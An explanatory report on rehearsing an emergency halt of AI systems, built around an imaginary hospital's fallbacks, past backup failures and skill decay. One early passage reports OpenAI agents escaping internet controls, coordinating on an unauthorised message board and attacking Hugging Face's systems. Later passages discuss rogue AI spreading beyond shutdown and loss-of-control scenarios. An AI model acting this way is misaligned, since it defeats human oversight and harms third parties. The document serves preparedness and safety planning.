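# Shutdown Drills and Readiness Testing for Operating Society Without AI

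## What an AI shutdown drill has to show

An AI shutdown drill is a rehearsal for an AI halt, which is an emergency stop of most or all advanced AI systems in a country or the world. Governments would order companies and public bodies to switch off these systems only as a last resort. The order would mainly cover large general-purpose models and AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act, for instance by searching records, placing orders or changing settings. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* recounts a much narrower shutdown in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to turn off two of its models. Customers who lose one model can usually switch to a competitor's, but in an AI halt the competitor's model would stop too.

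The usual reason for wanting such a measure is loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, from Homeland Security News Wire, describes a small-scale case from July 2026. During internal cyber-security tests, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems with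 reduced safeguards.

An AI halt helps only if three conditions hold, and a rehearsal has to produce evidence on each of them.

A shutdown drill has to show that the AI systems have stopped. A stop command may not be enough, because an agent may already have handed work to other software. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment it has already sent to another system, and that a quiet dashboard can suggest the problem is over while connected services go on processing earlier orders. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. The organisation should run this check on agents working as a team, since the July attack involved conduct that tests of single agents can miss.

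Essential services, meaning those whose loss would soon endanger life or public order, have to keep running without AI. Examples are power, water, hospitals, payments and emergency calls. Each needs a fallback, which is the people, equipment or simpler software that take over a task when AI is unavailable.

Services and AI have to restart in a safe order. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that lifting emergency measures before engineers have removed the threat puts everyone back where they were before the measures began. He proposes restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until someone has verified that the threat is gone. When ordinary services restart, staff also have to enter the work that piled up on paper into the computers.

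A failure in one of these places can undo success in another. For example, if hospitals and payment systems start to fail on the second day, the government will be under heavy pressure to lift the halt before anyone has found the fault that prompted it.

### A hospital as the running example

An imaginary regional hospital uses AI for triage (deciding which emergency patients need treatment soonest), scheduling and ordering drugs. Its written plans include a fallback for each of these tasks. The right-hand column of the table lists faults its managers do not know about.

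| Task | What the AI system does | Fallback | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Ranks arriving patients by urgency | Nurses rank patients with a printed scale | Nurses who joined in the past two years have never used the scale |
| Scheduling | Assigns beds, operating theatres and shifts | A coordinator works from a spreadsheet and a phone list | Many of the phone numbers are out of date |
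| Drug ordering | Watches stock and sends orders to the wholesaler | A pharmacist counts stock and orders by telephone | The wholesaler's telephone line now runs on AI too |

Engineers call this kind of fault a latent failure, meaning a fault in a standby system that goes unnoticed until someone tests the system or needs it. The wholesaler's telephone line shows why an AI halt differs from a local computer breakdown. If only the hospital's ordering agent failed, the pharmacist's call to the wholesaler would still go through. In a halt, the hospital and the wholesaler lose their AI at the same time, and a test inside the hospital alone would not reveal the problem.

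The hospital can look for such faults with several kinds of exercise, which is any planned rehearsal, from a discussion to a real interruption of service. In a tabletop exercise, the managers talk through a scenario while every system keeps running. They might realise that the wholesaler also uses AI, but only if somebody thinks to ask. A drill practises one defined procedure, usually against the clock. For example, the pharmacy might time how long three staff members take to count the insulin stock and phone in an order. In a live test, the hospital switches off the triage model for a few hours and the nurses use the printed scale with real patients. A live test exposes the most latent failures and carries the most risk.

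Real hospitals have run similar exercises for general computer failures. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage* describes one that simulated a suspected cyberattack in which the IT department cut every internet connection. It involved more than 40 command centres at six hospitals and other member organisations, with 600 active participants and 30 evaluators and controllers. Staff had over four months to prepare, so they probably did better than they would have in a surprise outage, but they still found gaps. Sibley Memorial Hospital realised it needed a list of its physicians' mobile numbers. The organisation's community physicians had to decide whether it was still safe to see patients on the third day without electronic records, as unread test results accumulated, and how to staff the extra work once the system came back. Although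 the exercise tested an IT outage rather than the loss of AI, the imaginary hospital would face the same questions about the third day and the backlog.

### How far firms and hospitals rely on AI in 2026

Whether an AI halt would be an inconvenience or an emergency depends on how much work is now done with AI, and surveys give very different answers. The broadest, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper summarised in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), covered executives at about 6,000 firms between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of the firms used some form of AI, with rates of 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% did not use it at all. About 89% of the firms had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years.

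Estimates of AI adoption among small American firms run as high as 86%. Goldman Sachs found that share in August 2026 among 2,473 alumni of its own business programme, who do not represent small firms at large. Only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations, The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, puts adoption among small firms at 66%, and 78% of the users in its survey said that limits on access would slow their growth, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. The lowest figure comes from US Census Bureau data. The Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the November 2025 data that about 11% of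 workers, weighting firms by employment, were using AI at work. Part of the gap comes from the wording of the questions. A manager whose staff draft emails with a chatbot may well answer no to the Census question and yes to the others.

Hospitals have gone further than most of these figures suggest. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic records systems in 2024, with the fastest growth in billing and scheduling. The dependence is also concentrated. Some 80% of hospitals took models from the supplier of their records system, and 86% of hospitals belonging to a larger group used predictive models, against 37% of independent ones. Generative AI, which writes text, was less common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% had it in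 the records system and a further 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Much predictive AI consists of modest statistical models that an order against "advanced" systems might spare, so a hospital planning for a shutdown cannot know what it would lose until the authorities define which systems the order covers.

None of these numbers measures dependence directly. A firm that uses AI every day may be able to drop it without harm, while another may use it in only one step that all its other work depends on. One of the few surveys on readiness comes from Kiteworks, a software vendor with an interest in the result. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed worked in organisations without a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

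### The off switch and what comes after it

The most detailed agenda for stopping AI comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers believe that the present course of AI development is likely to end in human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term Off Switch for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to stop all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide for an extended period. That authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The resulting moratorium, which they call a Halt, could last decades. It might begin with an emergency response to an immediate threat, followed by a pause of months to years while governments build something more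 durable. A shutdown drill would rehearse the emergency response.

Barnett and Scher accept that the political will for a Halt does not exist, and they mainly ask governments to preserve the option. Readers who don't share their estimate of the danger can still find this reasonable, since the same infrastructure would help against terrorism and other misuse. But a switch able to stop AI everywhere also gives great power to whoever holds it. They acknowledge that risk and answer it with multilateral enforcement and careful design, but the design does not exist yet. Their list of about 400 research questions includes the detailed plan of the Off Switch, the chain of command for a domestic shutdown, the right balance between false alarms and missed emergencies, and a suitable emergency response plan for companies and governments. They suggest war-gaming to clarify what the switch should look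 like.

Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, reach a similar conclusion without committing to a moratorium. They say that the risks of losing control of AI "remain unaddressed", that governments have no common framework for analysing or responding to them, and that there are no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want AI developers to set firm procedures for escalating an incident and to rehearse them regularly.

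Both works concentrate on detecting a dangerous system and stopping it. Somani and colleagues group their recommendations under detection, escalation, and containment. Barnett and Scher come closest to the hospital's problem when they ask about fail-safes that would stop failures from cascading through stock markets, power grids, and software. Those fail-safes would limit the damage that AI does, but they would not help a hospital that has to manage without it.

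Gruetzemacher goes further than either. He observes that very little work deals with what to do after an AI system has escaped human control, and he treats society's ability to withstand the countermeasures as a field of its own. He argues that the people who would order an emergency shutdown are more likely to do so when they should if they know the harm will be manageable, so stocks of food and medicine make the threat of a shutdown more credible. The argument is plausible, though nobody has tested it, and his examples mostly concern the loss of networks, electricity and supply chains. Even he pays little attention to a country that loses only its AI.

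### What anyone has rehearsed so far

As of late 2026, no government is known to have held a society-wide AI halt drill. Officials may have rehearsed parts of one in secret, but the public record contains only discussions and games. HSToday's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes the US federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, a four-hour session that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran with more than 50 experts in June 2024. Participants practised sharing information during a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system.

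RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 games that RAND held between June 2025 and February 2026. In each game, players faced one of five scenarios of AI advancing faster than governance, two of them about energy, and had to devise immediate and longer-term responses. RAND also ran a scenario named Robot Insurgency four times with different participants. The players first advised the US President on a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that OpenAI told Axios its teams also work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises.

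Sessions like these can reveal that two agencies both believe they are in charge, or that nobody knows whom to call. But nobody switches anything off, so the sessions don't test whether a model actually stops, whether a nurse can triage without it, or how long the restart takes.

### Whether a halt is possible at all

The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, partly because the systems run in data centres around the world, with backup arrangements that preserve the work in an outage. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) likewise says "there's no single plug to pull." Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is also on phones, laptops and networks, and that anyone shutting it down would first have to find all of it.

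*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) supports the sceptics on some points and contradicts them on others. It grades possible measures by technological readiness. Data-centre restrictions receive the top grade, meaning they face no technological hurdle. Restrictions on consumer computers receive the lowest, meaning they lack even a working prototype. The paper describes a shutdown as relatively straightforward if an AI system runs only in data centres. If the system has spread across personal computers, it is unclear whether a shutdown is feasible at all, and the methods listed for further research include cutting parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons. The grades are preliminary and cover only the technology, not whether anyone has the legal authority and staff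 to act.

Whether a halt can be prepared therefore depends largely on where AI systems run, and for now their location favours those who think it can. According to Mondaq, third-party data centres host nearly all current AI systems, so disconnecting users or closing the data centre would shut them down. Several bills before the US Congress would require developers to build in such controls. Axios reports that companies are experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour by AI agents, stop them and shut off their computing resources, and that OpenAI wants shutdown procedures for severe cases to run without human intervention. Barnett and colleagues warn that delay makes a halt harder, because the authorities have to know where the chips are before they can turn them off.

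The sceptics' case is strongest for a rogue system that has copied itself onto thousands of home computers. The commercial services that hospitals and banks buy are far easier to stop, because the provider can cut them off. The imaginary hospital would lose its triage model the day the provider obeyed the order, even if rogue copies survived elsewhere. An AI halt could therefore fail in its purpose and still deprive a country of the AI that its essential services use, so doubts about whether a halt would work are a poor reason to neglect the fallbacks. Gruetzemacher adds that a society could lose the ability to halt AI even without a rogue system, if people depended on AI for so long that they lost the skills to manage without it and could no longer agree to turn it off.

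## Know how unused backup equipment fails

People test working equipment whenever they use it, but an idle backup looks the same whether it works or not. If the imaginary hospital's triage model stopped, the nurses would know within minutes, because the rankings would disappear from their screens. Nobody might notice that the printed triage scales had been thrown away until the model stopped. Faults can also build up quickly. After a power failure at California's San Onofre nuclear plant in November 1985, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that five safety-related check valves had failed undetected in less than a year.

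Most latent failures in standby systems have one of five causes. Equipment ages. Maintenance staff finish a job and leave something shut or switched off. Somebody changes another part of the system, and the backup no longer works with it. A single event, such as a flood, disables the main system and the backup together. A backup that starts can still run out of fuel, water, batteries or people.

### Faults that a routine check would have found

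At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Emergency pumps started, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines blocked the water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) established that an operator saw the emergency pumps running 14 seconds into the accident but did not notice the two lights showing that the valves were shut. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves and open them.

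Plant staff had closed the valves two days earlier to test the emergency pumps. The President's Commission could not prove that they forgot to reopen them, but if they did, the test itself disabled the backup. The pumps worked, and a look at the valve lights would have revealed the fault. The commission also found that staff did not systematically check the valves when shifts changed. Elsewhere in the plant, a pipe had been hotter than 130°F for weeks, and staff had left open a valve that company procedures required them to close at that temperature. The eight minutes without emergency water probably made little difference, since most of the damage followed from a relief valve that stuck open.

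GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had a similar problem with its backups in 2017. On 31 January, copying from its main database to a standby fell behind and then stopped. An engineer trying to repair the standby began deleting what he thought was its data, and noticed a second or two later that he was working on the main server. According to GitLab's notes from that night (2017), only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB was left.

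The company had backups for this situation, but most of them were useless. One program was supposed to save a copy every 24 hours. At first the engineers could not find where it stored the files, which seemed to be only a few bytes in size. Every copy had failed because the program came from version 9.2 of the database software and the database ran on a newer version. The program sent warnings, but according to Vivian Voss's blog account of the incident, the company's email system had been rejecting them for months because of an unrelated change, and the staff took the silence to mean that the backups were working. Voss adds that the company had decided not to turn on its cloud provider's automatic snapshots for the database servers, partly to save money.

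GitLab recovered most of its data from a snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken by hand about six hours earlier for other work. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) estimates that the company permanently lost changes to roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Checking the size of the backup files would have revealed the problem. Restoring the whole database from the latest copy on a spare machine would have been a better check, because a file of the right size can still be unreadable.

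### Faults that only a realistic test would have found

Checking backup equipment just before an emergency doesn't always prevent failure. As Hurricane Sandy approached New York in October 2012, Mayor Michael Bloomberg said that city health teams were at the hospitals making sure their emergency generators worked, according to ProPublica's *Why do hospitals generators keep failing*. Two large Manhattan hospitals, NYU Langone Medical Center and Bellevue, then lost both normal and backup power. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Emergency backup generators don't always work when needed, probe finds* reports that staff had to evacuate nearly 1,000 patients in the dark. At least four hospitals in New York and New Jersey evacuated after generators failed, but there were no reports of deaths as a result, according to *Hurricane Sandy puts NJ hospital under extreme stress*.

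Some of the trouble was routine. Many hospital generators are 50 or more years old, according to a Consumer Reports investigation cited by Healthcare Facilities Today. Federal inspectors later surveyed hospitals in the storm's path for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Emergency Preparedness and Response During Superstorm Sandy* (2014). According to the Washington Examiner's summary of their findings, *Hospitals struggled during Sandy, report says*, accreditation bodies had already criticised 47 of the hospitals over their utilities, and several of these had tested their generators too rarely or incorrectly.

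Bellevue had a different problem. Its fuel pumps were in the basement, which flooded. No test run on a dry day would have revealed this weakness. A long test at full load, with the generators carrying everything the hospital needs, finds other faults that a short run misses, such as an engine that overheats after several hours or a tank that holds less fuel than the plan assumes. To find the flood risk, somebody has to list everything the generators need, including pumps, fuel lines and switchboards, and check which of them the storm that cuts the power could also reach.

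The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had a working backup that its operators had never seen run. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a tank of cold water that cools the reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor passes through pipes in the tank, condenses and flows back as water. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the December 2011 interim report by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, reconstructs what happened to it. After the earthquake on 11 March 2011, the condenser started automatically at 14:52. The operators then controlled the reactor's pressure by opening and closing one of the condenser's valves, and everything worked normally for about 45 minutes.

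At about 15:37 the tsunami flooded unit 1's power supplies, and a safety feature shut the condenser off. An electrical circuit was designed to close the condenser's valves if it detected a burst pipe. It also closed them if it lost battery power, which is a sensible precaution if only that circuit fails. In the tsunami, the circuit began closing the valves on an undamaged condenser just when the reactor needed it. The valves inside the reactor's containment probably lost their own power before they had fully closed. When TEPCO, the plant's owner, checked the condenser's tank in October 2011, it was about 65% full, against a normal level of about 80%. The committee concluded that the condenser had hardly cooled the reactor after the tsunami.

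Nobody on the shift realised at first that the valves might have closed. None of the operators responsible for unit 1 had ever seen the condenser in use, and their training had not prepared them to judge whether it was working. Senior colleagues had told some of them that it blew steam out of two vents in the wall with a roar. They could have checked for steam without electricity, but they didn't try until about 18:18, and then they stood where they couldn't see the vents. Their written procedures were of little use because whoever wrote them had assumed that the instruments would work and had not considered a loss of all power, including the batteries.

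The misunderstanding spread to the plant's emergency centre. At 17:15, engineers there calculated that the falling water would start to expose the fuel in about an hour. They should have realised from this that the condenser was not working, but the managers still assumed that it was and worried more about unit 2. At 18:25 the operators shut off the condenser themselves, fearing that its tank was running out of water. By about 21:30 they had checked the procedures and learned that the condenser could run for several hours without a refill.

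It is unclear how much difference better training would have made. Simulations by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2012) suggest that running the condenser early on could have prevented the core from melting. But the operators could not reopen the valves inside the containment from the control room without mains power. Knowing more about the condenser would probably not have got it running again, but everyone would have realized sooner that unit 1 needed another source of water. The operators got a diesel fire pump ready, but it could not push water into the reactor until somebody lowered the pressure. The committee found no evidence that anyone prepared on 11 March to lower the pressure or to pump in water with fire engines.

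The condenser worked as designed, so a routine test would have found nothing wrong. A realistic test would have been to cut the battery power during a planned shutdown and have the operators work out whether the condenser was still running.

The tsunami was also a shared cause of failure, on a much larger scale. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a large earthquake off Fukushima could flood the site to a height of 15.7 metres. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Investigation Report* (2011), the company treated this result as hypothetical, and its defences assumed a tsunami of about 6 metres. The water reached the seawater pumps, most of the emergency generators and most of the power panels. Two generators, belonging to units 2 and 4, stayed dry but couldn't supply power because the electrical rooms they depended on had flooded.

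The Swedish nuclear regulator, SKI, calls such events common cause initiators because they disturb a plant and also disable a safety system needed to respond. SKI's *Identification of common cause initiators in IRS database* often traces them to electrical distribution and control systems, and warns that most plants' risk analyses model them poorly. Cold weather similarly disrupted the Texas grid in 2021 and disabled some of the generating units meant to restart it.

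Supplies were short at Fukushima too. The emergency centre had no batteries for the dead instruments, so staff took some from contractors' offices and from buses. At unit 3, where some battery power had survived, the operators switched off any equipment they could spare to make the power last.

Shutting down one system before its replacement is ready is also dangerous. At Unit 3, operators shut down a cooling system by hand without having prepared another, and the reactor received no water for more than six hours. At the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, staff checked that the substitute worked before switching to it. The committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) acknowledges that Daini had an easier task because it still had outside power, but still judges the response at Daiichi inappropriate.

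### How often tested backups fail

These four cases are well known because the backups failed, so they are weak evidence of how often backups fail in general. Even at Fukushima, the tested equipment worked well at first. When the earthquake cut off outside power, the emergency generators started, and they were supplying all six reactors when the tsunami arrived. At units 3 and 4, the only generator that didn't start was out of service for inspection.

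The survey of hospitals after Sandy comes closer to giving a failure rate because it included hospitals that had no trouble. The Washington Examiner reports that about half of the hospitals that lost power had problems with their backup generators. But Sandy flooded many buildings, so the rate in an ordinary power cut could be much lower.

To measure a failure rate, engineers have to count every time a backup was needed or tested, including the times it worked. They also have to record how long it ran, since a generator can start and then stop an hour later. Idaho National Laboratory's *Isolation Condenser Executive Summary* takes this approach, using operating records from 1987 to 1993 for the five US commercial reactors that had isolation condensers. It compares the result with the figures assumed in the plants' own risk analyses. The laboratory's 2013 update, *Isolation Condenser 1998–2011*,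 also counts the time when a condenser was unavailable because staff were testing or repairing it.

The same method applies to emergency diesel generators, which nuclear plants test regularly. The rate it gives applies to the conditions in the records, so even very good results in monthly tests are weak evidence of how the generators would perform in a flood.

One hospital's own tests provide only weak evidence. A fallback that fails one time in four would still pass ten independent tests in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Hospitals that pooled their results would find out much sooner how reliable their fallbacks are.

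### The same faults in fallbacks for AI

No country has been through an AI halt, so there are no records of how fallbacks for AI fail during one. The imaginary hospital can still use the five causes to decide where to look for weaknesses in its fallbacks.

| Cause | Possible fault in the hospital's fallback | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | The old scheduling program is on a server that no longer starts | Start the program and log in |
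| Maintenance | A technician turned off manual drug ordering during an upgrade and never turned it back on | Place an order by hand after each upgrade |
| Change elsewhere | The old program cannot open records in the current format | Load this week's records into it |
| Shared cause | The wholesaler's telephone line and the hospital's ordering system both need AI | Ask suppliers what they would lose in a halt, then test together |
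| Supplies | Paper forms run out on the second day | Run the fallback with normal patient numbers for more than a day |

Retired software is the closest parallel to GitLab's backups. When the hospital moved scheduling to AI, it may have kept the old program as a backup but stopped paying for it. The licence could lapse without affecting daily work, and staff would first see the expiry message during the halt. Even a valid licence may cover only the five people who maintain the program, when sixty would need it. A routine login would reveal an expired licence, but the hospital would need a whole shift to log in at once to find out that the licence covers too few people.

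The hospital may also have dismissed the coordinators who assigned beds, or moved them to other jobs. Its plan would then name a role that nobody fills. A manager can discover this by calling everyone on the list. It is harder to tell whether the people who remain could do the work for several days, partly because their skills fade when they don't practise. Two trained coordinators might manage a four-hour test easily but be exhausted by the second night of a real halt.

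Paper forms can be missing or out of date. If a hospital added a new allergy check to its computer system but not to the form, nurses working on paper would skip the check without knowing it. To find such gaps, staff should fill in a form for a recent patient and compare it with the electronic record. The hospital should also keep printed copies, since staff may not be able to reach the system that stores the template.

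To find shared causes of failure, the hospital has to question its suppliers. It should ask its electronic records company, which probably also provides its predictive models, whether the rest of the records system would keep working if the company turned the models off. It should also ask whether the support desk could still help staff reinstall old software. If AI agents answer the support calls, that help would disappear at the same time as the triage model.

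During a live test, the hospital can follow the practice at Fukushima Daini by having the pharmacist telephone an order to the wholesaler and confirm that a person has received it before anyone switches off the ordering agent. In a real halt, the provider might cut off the agent without notice, and the pharmacist would have to rely on the results of the last test.

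## Know how fast people lose the skill to work without AI

In an AI halt, most tasks would fall to people who used to do the work by hand or could learn to. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how skills fade without practice, mostly in laboratories and the armed forces. Research on people who work alongside AI is only a few years old, and its results are less settled.

### How fast unused skills fade

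*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped practising and later took a test. It measured skill loss in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person who loses one standard deviation drops to the level of the 16th-weakest of 100 people who have just finished training.

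| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.03 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.54 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.95 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.42 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.04 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.28 |

Skills clearly fade, but the table does not give a reliable monthly rate. The losses vary irregularly from row to row because each row covers different studies of different tasks. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and 88% come from laboratory studies.

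Skill loss depends heavily on the kind of task. The average loss was 1.00 when researchers scored people on accuracy and 0.32 when they scored them on speed. People also lost more skill on mental tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75). Ranking patients with a printed triage scale is a mental task that depends on accuracy, so nurses would probably lose the skill fairly quickly. People did much worse when the test conditions differed from the training conditions, although only four results support this. A nurse who learned the scale in a quiet classroom may struggle with it in a crowded emergency department.

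A newer analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), uses 1,344 results from 457 reports and covers only skills with a physical component. It estimates that people who don't use such a skill lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months if the measure is accuracy, and after about 13 months if it is speed.

People relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, compares this to riding a bicycle after many years: the rider wobbles at first and soon rides smoothly. In resuscitation, however, the patient may die before the rescuer's skill returns, because the first chest compressions can decide the outcome. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying. An AI halt would put many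 workers in the same position, because they would perform worst in the first hours.

Airline pilots are a common example of people who lose manual skills to automation. Fortune (2025) refers to earlier evidence that aviation has relied too much on automation at the expense of safety, but it doesn't give the rate at which pilots lose the skill of flying by hand. Findings on other tasks conflict. Earlier reviews concluded that people keep continuous skills, such as tracking a moving target, better than fixed sequences, such as preflight checks. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, though they suspected that the mix of tasks in their data had distorted the result, and Tatel found no consistent difference. Planners should therefore test both kinds of skill.

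### Experienced doctors in Poland

Workers who use AI often keep doing part of the job themselves, so studies of people who stopped practising may not apply to them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looks at doctors who examine the colon with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

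Four Polish centres introduced the AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the AI came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the tool. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

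Before they had AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations on days without AI (22.4%). The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

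If AI caused the fall, forgetting how to do the work is unlikely to be the reason, because the doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and still did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and focused when they have to decide without it. They cite a 2020 experiment on mammograms (breast X-rays) in which doctors detected less when they expected help from AI.

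But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against blaming AI alone.

The patients and the workload had both changed. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of patients had come for an examination. Poland had also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The two centres with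 the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, perhaps partly because their earlier rates were high by chance.

The result for examinations with AI also makes the cause harder to identify. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Their own searching may have worsened so much that AI could not make up for it, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study is a good reason for hospitals to measure their own staff's performance, but planners should not use its six-point drop to estimate how much performance would fall in a halt.

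### People who learn with AI

People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill to do it alone. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 mostly junior software developers, who had to write code with a programming library they did not know. A random group of them had an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

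Developers who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged below 40% on the quiz. Seven who wrote the code themselves and asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. These subgroups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scores may partly reflect skill they already had. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it can't show how much they remembered months later.

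*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found no loss of skill. Beginners who had practised with an AI code generator did about as well without it as beginners who had never had one. They did slightly better a week later, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also had to modify code by hand during the training, which may have protected their skills.

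The effect also appears outside programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better with AI, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up. In a halt, a worker who gives up leaves the task to colleagues who are already short of time.

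### Rusty staff, untrained staff and missing staff

There are three ways a workforce can lose the ability to work without AI. A refresher drill reminds people of a procedure they once knew, so it fixes only one of the three.

Experienced workers get rusty. A senior nurse who used the printed triage scale for ten years before the AI arrived may be slow and make mistakes on the first day of a halt. Because relearning is quick, an hour or two of practice could restore much of her skill. But a drill may not be enough if the problem is attention. The Polish doctors had regular days without AI, and their detection rate still fell.

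Newer workers may never have learned the skill. The nurses who joined the imaginary hospital in the past two years never learned the scale, so they need the full original training, not a refresher, followed by supervised practice with patients. Some evidence suggests that this group is growing. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer learners practise differently from earlier ones in a way that fits AI use, though it does not prove that AI is the cause. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a "skill pipeline problem" in software: if companies hire fewer junior developers, and AI teaches those they do hire less, fewer people will become senior developers. It cites a Stanford finding that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022.

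Teams may also be too small to do the work without AI. Suppose six coordinators at the imaginary hospital used to make 300 scheduling decisions a day, or 50 each, and the hospital kept only two of them after it bought the scheduling AI. Out of practice, those two might manage 35 each, or 70 in total. A refresher drill that fully restored their skill would bring them back to 50 each, but the hospital could still make only 100 of its 300 daily decisions.

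To close that gap, the hospital needs more people or less work. It could keep a list of former coordinators who have agreed to return, since they would relearn the job faster than a newcomer could learn it. The list will shrink as they retire or move away. Otherwise, the hospital has to decide in advance what can wait, such as planned operations.

### What to measure on an AI-free day

On an AI-free day, staff do their normal work with the AI switched off. Managers can use the day to test how much of that work staff can still do. They should record how many tasks each worker completes per hour, how many of those contain errors, and how many tasks people abandon or pass to someone else. Asking staff whether they could cope is a poor substitute because people may not notice that their skills have declined, as *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* warns.

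Managers should report results separately for workers who did the job before AI arrived and those who joined later, because an average would hide the difference. If ten experienced nurses each rank 12 patients an hour correctly and ten newer ones each rank only four, the average is eight, but a night shift made up entirely of newer nurses would average four.

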